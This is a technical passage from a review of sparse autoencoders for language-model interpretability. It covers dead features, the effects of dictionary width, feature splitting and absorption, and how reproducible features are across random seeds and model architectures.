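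In Simon and colleagues' implementation, AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead features first, so those with negative pre-activations still receive no gradient. AuxK helps indirectly, by keeping many features' pre-activations positive when they would otherwise drop below zero and the features would die, as happens when the winning features shrink their activations early in training. For $\gamma$ between 10 and 20, this can determine whether the dictionary recovers. When $\gamma$ is 30 or more, most dead features are negative from the start, and AuxK has little effect on them. On layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%, while centring reduced it to almost zero.

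An SAE with fewer dead features can still reconstruct activations less well. On the attention outputs of layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, AuxK left 98 of 32,768 features dead and Active Subspace Initialization left 5,308, yet the SAE trained with Active Subspace Initialization had better reconstruction. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their largest dictionaries and concluded that the features AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

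## What changes when the dictionary is made wider?

Widening a dictionary adds features, but many of the added ones may never activate. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They counted a feature as dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. Multiplying each width by the share of features that did activate gives the number of live features:

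| Nominal width | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The third dictionary is eight times as wide as the second but has only 4.3 times as many live features.

Even the number of live features does not measure how many concepts the model has, because several live features may describe one concept and one live feature may mix several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the share of dead features measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that we need further evidence to identify the live features with features of the model.

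### Width in the death formulas

Width affects the share of features that are dead before training under TopK, but not under ReLU. The ReLU share is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ measures the size of the mean activation relative to the variation around it. This share does not depend on the width $n$, because each ReLU feature activates based only on its own pre-activation. A ReLU SAE eight times as wide therefore starts with eight times as many dead and live features.

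The TopK share, $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, does depend on width, because $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. As $\gamma$ grows, the share approaches $1 - k/n$. For $k = 64$, the limits at two widths are

$$1 - \frac{64}{8{,}192} = 99.22\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{64}{65{,}536} = 99.90\%.$$

Both dictionaries have exactly 64 live features in the limit, so all 57,344 extra features are dead. With a smaller offset, widening helps a little. At $\gamma = 4.26$, the number of live features grows from about 640 to about 1,180, although the dead share also rises from 92% to 98%. Raising $k$ to 512 along with the width would keep the dead share at 92%, but the code would have eight times as many active features.

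These figures describe untrained SAEs on activations with a large mean offset, which centring removes. Widening the dictionary is a poor substitute for centring. In the ESM3 experiment by Simon and colleagues, centring improved the coverage of biological concepts more than a fourfold increase in width did. The extra width added only 12 concepts without centring and 27 with it.

### Why more features die during training

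More features can die during training when the dictionary is wider, even if all of them start alive. A feature learns only from tokens on which it is active. In a TopK SAE of width $n$, the average feature is active on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens. With $k = 64$, that is one token in 128 at a width of 8,192 and one in 1,024 at 65,536.

Longer training makes up for only part of this. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. On GPT-2 small, an eightfold increase in width therefore requires about 3.5 times as many tokens, but the average feature is still active on fewer than half as many tokens as before. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens each feature learns from would approach zero.

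The extra features also tend to represent rarer concepts. If each feature stands for one concept, a dictionary reduces its error most by covering the common concepts first. A concept that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens is missing from a sample of $U$ independent tokens with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, this probability is 37% for a sample of 10 million tokens and 0.03% for 80 million. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, use this formula to explain why wide dictionaries need varied data, but warn that tokens in running text are not independent.

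A feature that has correctly learned this concept has the same 37% chance of never activating in a 10-million-token test, so some features that appear dead in very wide dictionaries may just activate rarely.

Competition between features can also cause dead features. If two features point in nearly the same direction and the stronger one already reconstructs a concept, little error remains for the weaker one to correct. Under TopK, the weaker one may also fall outside the top $k$. The share of dead features alone is not enough to tell whether competition or a lack of data caused them.

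The dead share also rises with width outside language models. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) covers models of heart recordings, using SAEs that always have 96 active features. It reports that the average dead share rose from 2% at an expansion factor of 1 to 60% at 32, while reconstruction did not improve steadily with width.

But width alone does not determine the share of dead features. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary had 7% dead features, while Templeton and colleagues had 65% in a dictionary twice as wide. Gao and colleagues used TopK with AuxK, whereas Templeton and colleagues used a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The models and the amounts of training also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

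A low share of dead features also does not guarantee that the SAE uses its width well, since the features that AuxK revives may add little to reconstruction. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, at expansion factors of 32 or more, Active Subspace Initialization matched or beat AuxK with half as many parameters.

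### How much reconstruction improves

Three studies of the residual stream allow a comparison of dictionaries that differ eightfold in width but have the same number of active features.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. It gives the squared error as a share of the activations' variance:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

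Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps $k$ features per token on average. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of eight widths on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

| Source | Model | Active features | Widths | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
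| Gao and colleagues, from the formula | GPT-4 | 32 | 16,384 and 131,072 | 0.51 and 0.42 of variance | 17% |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16k and 128k | 0.35 and 0.28 of variance | 19% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 44 | 12,288 and 98,304 | 1.46 and 1.14 (squared error) | 22% |

The agreement is close for three different models and training methods. Making a dictionary eight times as wide removes about a fifth of the error.

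The gains also shrink as the dictionary grows. In Leask and colleagues' series, the first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 features, reduced the error by 18%, while the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, reduced it by 6%. The second term of the GPT-4 formula does not contain $n$, so it sets a floor on the error that widening the dictionary cannot lower. With 32 active features, this floor is about 20% of the variance. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues fitted the formula at a single layer, so the floor may differ at other layers.

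The coefficient of $\ln k \ln n$ is negative, so widening the dictionary reduces the error more when more features are active. An eightfold increase in width reduces the error by 17% with 32 active features and by 22% with 128.

Widening the dictionary helps more when training is longer. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, going from 16k to 128k features raised explained variance from 0.653 to 0.720 with 1.28 billion training tokens, but only from 0.639 to 0.673 with 128 million. The wider dictionary also needed more varied data. To come within 0.005 of the best result for its width, the 16k dictionary needed 20 million different activations and the 128k dictionary needed 160 million. Repeating a smaller sample did not make up the difference. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest gaps between widths may be noise.

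The number of active features (L0) can matter more than the width. At a width of 32k, a JumpReLU SAE with about 100 active features explained 0.763 of the variance, while a BatchTopK SAE with 32 explained 0.680. Koriagin and colleagues' fitted ceiling for 32 active features is 0.760, at any width and with unlimited data. Some of the gain may come from the different encoders, but a comparison of widths means little unless L0 is the same.

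Error also falls partly because a wider dictionary offers more features to choose from, which is why Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair. Picking one feature out of 16,384 takes 14 bits and picking one out of 131,072 takes 17, so a code with 32 active features can carry about 96 more bits in the wider dictionary. An infinitely wide dictionary could have a feature for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but this would not explain anything about the activations.

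Even very wide dictionaries leave out information that the model uses. When Gao and colleagues spliced the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered measure, with zero ablation as the baseline.

None of these figures comes from MLP outputs. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper gives indirect evidence that a dictionary for MLP outputs must cover many directions. They kept only the strongest principal directions of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many were needed to recover 95% of the loss. MLP outputs needed 78% of the directions, attention outputs 25% and the residual stream 86%. This does not show how many features an MLP output contains, since features can outnumber directions. Researchers could directly measure the effect of width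 on MLP-output dictionaries with the pairs of dictionaries in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Widening a dictionary can also change the features that were already there. In feature splitting, several more specific features in a wider dictionary replace one broad feature from a narrower dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an example in the hidden neurons of their one-layer model. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64 text.

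Splitting can make two dictionaries look different when they cover exactly the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an ideal case in which several narrow features divide up a broad one without overlap. They measure the similarity of two features by

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}},$$

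which is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. If a narrow feature accounts for a share $s$ of the broad feature's squared activation, its similarity to the broad one is $\sqrt{s}$. For three parts with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the similarities are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A researcher who requires a similarity of 0.7 would find a match for only one of the three parts, although together they reproduce the broad feature perfectly.

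In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that contain its concept, because a more specific feature represents both the general and the specific concept. Suppose a model represents "city" along a direction $g$ and "Paris" along a perpendicular direction $s$, both of unit length, so that its activation on the word "Paris" is $g + s$. A dictionary with the directions $g$ and $s$ reconstructs this activation with two active features and an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second direction is $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the dictionary needs only one active feature, and the penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second dictionary has the lower total loss on this input. Its "city" feature then activates on London and Rome but not on Paris.

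Anyone who used that feature to test whether a model recognises cities would wrongly conclude that the model does not recognise Paris as one. Better reconstruction does not rule out this error. In Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs with 32k and 64k features, explained variance and absorption both increased as they added more varied training data.

### Is there a correct width?

Leask and colleagues question whether a dictionary of the right width would contain each of the model's features exactly once. They call such features canonical units, and require the set to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested the last two requirements and found problems with both.

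SAE stitching tests completeness by inserting features from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Despite its name, it involves no trained map between models. The error should fall if an inserted feature carries information that the narrower SAE lacks. It should rise if the narrower SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

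Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity. On GPT-2 small, they treated a feature as new if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrow dictionary. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE of 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The narrow SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than when it was inactive, while the wide SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The narrow SAE was therefore missing something, not just describing it more coarsely.

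Features above the threshold mostly carried information that the narrow SAE already had. Swapping them in for their counterparts reduced the number of active features and, on average, the error. By adding the new features and then swapping the others, Leask and colleagues could move step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. However, the threshold is a rule of thumb that they chose by inspecting the data, and they used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma 2 2B.

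Wider dictionaries are more complete, but their features may be combinations of simpler ones. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine features can have a separate one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. Training for sparsity favours the nine combined features, even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

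Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. These parts resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar width. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

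This is good evidence that many features in wide dictionaries have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of the difference between features unexplained. A direction for Einstein could lie close to the direction for scientists simply because the two concepts are related. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

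### Training several widths at once

Another response is to train one dictionary to work at several widths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes designs that require reconstruction at more than one dictionary width. The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is the best-known example. It orders its features and reconstructs the activation several times, first from a small group at the start of the list and then from larger groups that contain it. The loss adds up the errors:

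$$L = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \ldots, m_r\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ features.

The "Paris" example shows why this should discourage absorption. Suppose the small group contains the "city" feature but neither more specific feature. If "city" is inactive on Paris, the small group's squared error is $\lVert g + s \rVert^2 = 2$. If it is active, the error is $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 1$. Absorption adds 1 to the loss but reduces the sparsity penalty by only $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda$, about $0.59\lambda$. Ignoring shrinkage, the total loss is therefore lower with "city" active whenever $\lambda$ is below about 1.7.

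This protection can increase the error at full width, because an SAE trained only on that error can always do at least as well there, given the same sparsity and perfect training. The example covers only features in different groups, so absorption within a group remains possible. The calculation shows what the loss favours but does not measure how much absorption falls in practice.

### Choosing widths for a comparison of models

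Two dictionaries of different widths can contain different features even if they are trained on the same activations of the same model. One may have a single "base64" feature where the other has three narrower ones, or a "city" feature that activates on Paris when the other's does not. If a researcher compared two models using dictionaries of different widths, these mismatches would look like differences between the models.

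However, dictionaries of the same width do not necessarily capture both models in equal detail. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. Koriagin and colleagues' results for Qwen3 are consistent with this. With 32k features on the residual stream near the middle of each model, explained variance was 0.796 for the 1.7B model but 0.743 for the 8B model. A researcher comparing a small model with a large one therefore has to choose between equal width and equal reconstruction quality.

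A sound comparison starts with the same dictionary width, L0 and amount of training for both models, and counts live features on the same text. If the live counts still differ substantially, the researcher can adjust the widths until the counts match. It also helps to train dictionaries of at least two widths for each model, because the disagreement between two widths on one model provides a baseline. Only disagreement between the models beyond that baseline is evidence that they represent something differently.

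## Do separately trained autoencoders find the same features?

Two SAEs can learn different features even if they have the same width and were trained on the same data from the same model. Researchers have to pair the features of the two SAEs before they can count how many are shared, because an SAE's features have no fixed order. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way can turn feature 7 into feature 2,041 without changing any reconstruction.

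### Pairing features by direction

One way to pair features is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which equals the inner product because the directions have unit length. Each feature in the first dictionary pairs with the feature in the second whose direction is most similar. The mean maximum cosine similarity is the average similarity of these pairs.

With this method, several features may end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs features one-to-one, maximizing their total similarity. Suppose feature $a_1$ has a similarity of 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.8 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.85 with $b_1$ and 0.3 with $b_2$. Matching each feature to its most similar partner would pair both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, since this gives a total of 1.65, compared with 1.2 for the other one-to-one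 assignment.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They call a feature shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Requiring unique partners makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, matched features in GPT-2 SAEs with and without this requirement, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

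### The basis problem

Cosine similarities between the feature directions of two SAEs are meaningful only if both dictionaries describe the same vector space, as they do when both SAEs are trained on the same MLP output. SAEs trained on different models describe different spaces, even if the models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

Suppose model A has two activation coordinates and represents "French" along $(1, 0)$ and "code" along $(0, 1)$. Model B computes exactly the same things, but its activations are those of A rotated by 90 degrees:

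$$y = Rx, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

B's direction for French is then $(0, 1)$ and its direction for code is $(-1, 0)$. The two French features have a cosine similarity of 0, while A's code feature and B's French feature have a cosine similarity of 1. Matching by direction would therefore treat A's code feature and B's French feature as a perfect match.

The rotation does not change what model B computes. Where A multiplies $x$ by a later weight matrix $V$, B multiplies $Rx$ by $VR^\top$ and gets the same result, since $VR^\top R x = Vx$. Training on text therefore does little to make two models use the same directions.

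The feature activations are unaffected by the rotation. If A's SAE detects a feature with encoder row $w$, B's SAE can detect it with $Rw$, and

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rx - Rb_{dec}) + b = w \cdot (x - b_{dec}) + b.$$

For example, if A's activation vector is $(2, 0.5)$, then B's is $(-0.5, 2)$. With zero biases, the French feature has an activation of 2 in both. A researcher can therefore run both models on the same text and compute the correlation between two features' activations across tokens. This correlation is 1 for the two French features. Both models must split text into the same tokens for this method to work.

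In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, changing only the random seed. Most features had a close match by decoder cosine. They then applied a random rotation to one of the dictionaries. This preserved every angle within that dictionary, but no pair of features between the dictionaries reached a cosine of 0.7 afterward.

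Activation correlation is also incomplete, because it ignores what a feature adds to the SAE's output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly. They define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. If the model's later computation is linear, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two features' effects on the output.

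As an alternative to one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, they use optimal transport, which can divide a feature among several partners in proportion to squared activation. When a broad feature in one autoencoder splits into three narrow ones in another, the Hungarian algorithm can match only one of the three to the broad feature. In the ideal case, optimal transport matches all three and assigns each its share of the broad feature.

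### An early comparison on MLP outputs

*Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, a 2023 student project at MIT, compared models using SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The students used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, plus versions of the two larger models trained on deduplicated data. They trained SAEs on the first four layers with expansion factors from 1 to 32, using 100 million tokens for each SAE.

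On Pythia-70M, SAEs whose widths differed by a factor of two had a mean maximum cosine similarity of about 0.87. Layer 0 SAEs from two models, one trained on the original data and the other on the deduplicated data, had a similarity of only about 0.4, among the lowest values in the study. The baseline was about 0.15, based on SAEs from different layers and on random weights.

That baseline is about what would be expected by chance. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 8 has 4,096 features. The highest cosine between a fixed direction and 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions is about 0.16 on average.

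The comparison across widths is sound in one respect, because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations of the same model. But the similarity was much lower when the students matched features from the wider dictionary to features in the narrower one, so the result shows only that wide dictionaries contain close matches for most narrow-dictionary features, not that the two dictionaries hold the same features. The result also lacks a reference point, because neither baseline measures how similar two SAEs of equal width would be.

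The models for the original and deduplicated data were trained separately, so a low cosine similarity could mean that their features differ or only that their bases do. A value of 0.4 is still well above chance, which suggests that the two bases are partly aligned, as could happen if both models started from the same initial weights. Without an estimate of that alignment, we can't infer from 0.4 how many features the models share.

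For models of different sizes, the students used activation correlations, which avoid the basis problem, and found higher correlations between models closer in size. Random weights gave a correlation of about 0.40, so only scores well above that mean much. The comparison was at layer 0, where the MLP's output depends only on the current token because Pythia's attention and MLP process the same input in parallel. Agreement at this layer shows that two models have features for similar sets of tokens, but does not show whether they share features that depend on context.

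The SAEs also left out information that the model uses. Replacing an MLP output with its SAE reconstruction raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 25 to 31, an increase in loss of $\ln(31/25) \approx 0.22$ per token, which is substantial for an MLP output. The similarity scores describe only the part of the MLP output that the SAEs captured, and the models could be more or less similar in the rest.

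### Comparing how features are arranged

Another approach to the basis problem is to compare the relations between features instead of the features themselves. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the residual streams of several pairs of models. They paired features by activation correlation, then built two matrices with one row per pair. Each row of $X$ contains the decoder direction of the first model's feature, and the same row of $Y$ contains the decoder direction of its partner in the second model.

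They compared the matrices with two measures that a rotation does not affect:

- **Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** reduces each matrix to its strongest directions. It then looks for weights $a$ and $b$ that make $Xa$ and $Yb$ correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, repeats this for further independent weights and averages the correlations. If $Y$ is a rotated copy of $X$, so that $Y = XR^\top$, then $b = Ra$ gives $Yb = Xa$ and a correlation of 1.
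- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** computes the distance between every two rows of $X$, does the same for $Y$, and measures whether the two lists of distances have a similar ranking. In the two-dimensional example, French and code are equally far apart in both models.

Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. SVCCA is insensitive to much of the stretching that changes the distances RSA compares, so the gap between the two scores suggests that the two sets of directions are related by a linear map that is far from a pure rotation. Middle layers were the most similar, and similarity at layer 0 was not significantly different from chance.

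Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular concepts. For 24 features about emotions, layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not significant.

These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs without a shared word among their top tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of pairs. They also used only 22,500 tokens to pair features in the Gemma models, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 had about two activations to correlate. The study is good evidence that features which respond to the same words have related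 arrangements in different models, but it does not show that most features have a counterpart.

### Features across architectures

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a similarly sized model built on Mamba, an architecture without attention. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the highest activation correlation with any Mamba feature across a million tokens.

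They made the same measurement between two Pythia models trained with different seeds, and between two sets of SAEs on a single Pythia model. The average highest correlations were:

| Compared with the original Pythia SAEs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The Mamba result falls 0.26 short of a perfect correlation, but 0.19 of that shortfall appears even when only the SAEs differ. Changing the model seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02. Most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from the SAEs. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.02, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features for each match.

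Wang and colleagues found that more than 30% of Pythia features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, but the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features in a pair responded to the same theme but to different degrees. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

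### Two seeds on one model

Any claim that two models differ needs a control that compares two sets of SAEs trained on the same model. Without this control, the Mamba comparison would be hard to interpret. For MLP outputs, Paulo and Belrose provide the clearest such control.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each were trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed for their initial weights. They shared 42% of their features, counting a feature as shared when its encoder and decoder directions matched. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Because both the model and the SAE width changed, model size alone can't be assumed to explain the drop.

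Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

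Wider dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap between seeds, and longer training increased it. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more between seeds than those on the residual stream, but on Pythia they did not. Results from the residual stream therefore don't reliably predict how reproducible an MLP-output dictionary will be.

Two SAEs can also have similar features because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which may explain some of the matches between the dictionaries of neighbouring layers.

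The control, which compares autoencoders trained with different seeds, has to use the same measure as the comparison between models. The 42% figure comes from cosine similarities, which don't work across models, so it can't serve directly as the baseline for a study that uses activation correlations. Such a study would also have to compute activation correlations between seeds, as Wang and colleagues did.

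### Which features recur

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual features recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They classed about 52% of features as stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% as unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

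Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and in 11% of those for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues then set features to zero, removing four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones.

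Unstable features still have some structure. Their directions lie in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable features, with an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension instead of 80%. This part of the space is largely the same in every run. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features describe another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions do.

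A test on synthetic data shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features with generic directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the same plane but divided it into different directions, because a crowded plane can be divided in many ways. Counting matched features would miss the shared plane, which could be detected by comparing the spaces the features span. The test shows that crowding can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all of them in a real model.

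Training 96 SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict them from a single run. Their SAEs had 8,192 features and were trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M after layer 3. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each feature, including how often it is active and how much it contributes to reconstruction. At $k = 64$, the classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone achieved 61%, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

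The best single statistic, at 82%, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions. A crowded feature might also match the wrong feature nearby, so they compared activations. They found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched features, but at most 0.03 with the second-best match, so most of the matches are real.

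The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models without retraining. It scored 77% on GPT-2 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. The test left out rarely active features and those that recurred in only some of the seeds, so it covered the clearer cases. Nobody has shown that the same statistics work for MLP outputs, but computing them there would take only one trained SAE and a sample of text.

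### Making features more reproducible

The share of features that are stable depends on the type of encoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 60% of the JumpReLU features were stable, compared with 50% for TopK. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, 76 to 81% of features were stable, but these SAEs explained only 83 to 86% of the variance. Wang and colleagues also used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which may partly explain why their correlations between seeds were so high.

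Longer training helps up to a point, but features take more data to settle than reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. With BatchTopK, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of features matched by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

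Looser criteria can hide this. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave 67% of features the same partner, but most of these partners were not close. In one example from a ReLU SAE, a feature for medical topics had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Even the strict figures may overestimate agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index, which suggests the SAEs started from the same weights.

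Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if they have the same objective, the data is sufficient, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of its features. More data helps meet the sufficiency condition but cannot make the best solution unique. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the unstable share of GPT-2 features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

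In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On the residual stream of Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that matched across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, so the number of matching features rose only from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

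The low starting point is surprising beside the other results:

| Source | Activations | Width | Criterion | Share recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP output | 32,768 | encoder and decoder, two seeds | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder, two seeds | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder, at least 95% of 95 other seeds | 52% |
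| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | decoder, both other seeds | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | encoder and decoder, three seeds | under 2% |

The last two rows come from the same layer of the same model. The stricter criterion does not explain the gap between them, because fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features passed 0.7 even on the decoder alone. The widths differ only by a factor of two, so the training procedure probably matters a great deal. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share of the features they labelled rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. A baseline from another study, even one on the same model, could therefore be badly wrong, so researchers have to measure it on SAEs trained the same way as the ones they are comparing.

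Gerasimov and colleagues found a way to raise stability. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method compares features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, so it works only for SAEs trained on the same activations. Finding common features in two models with different bases requires another method, such as training a single dictionary on both from the start.

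## Can a sparse code carry a representation from one model into another?

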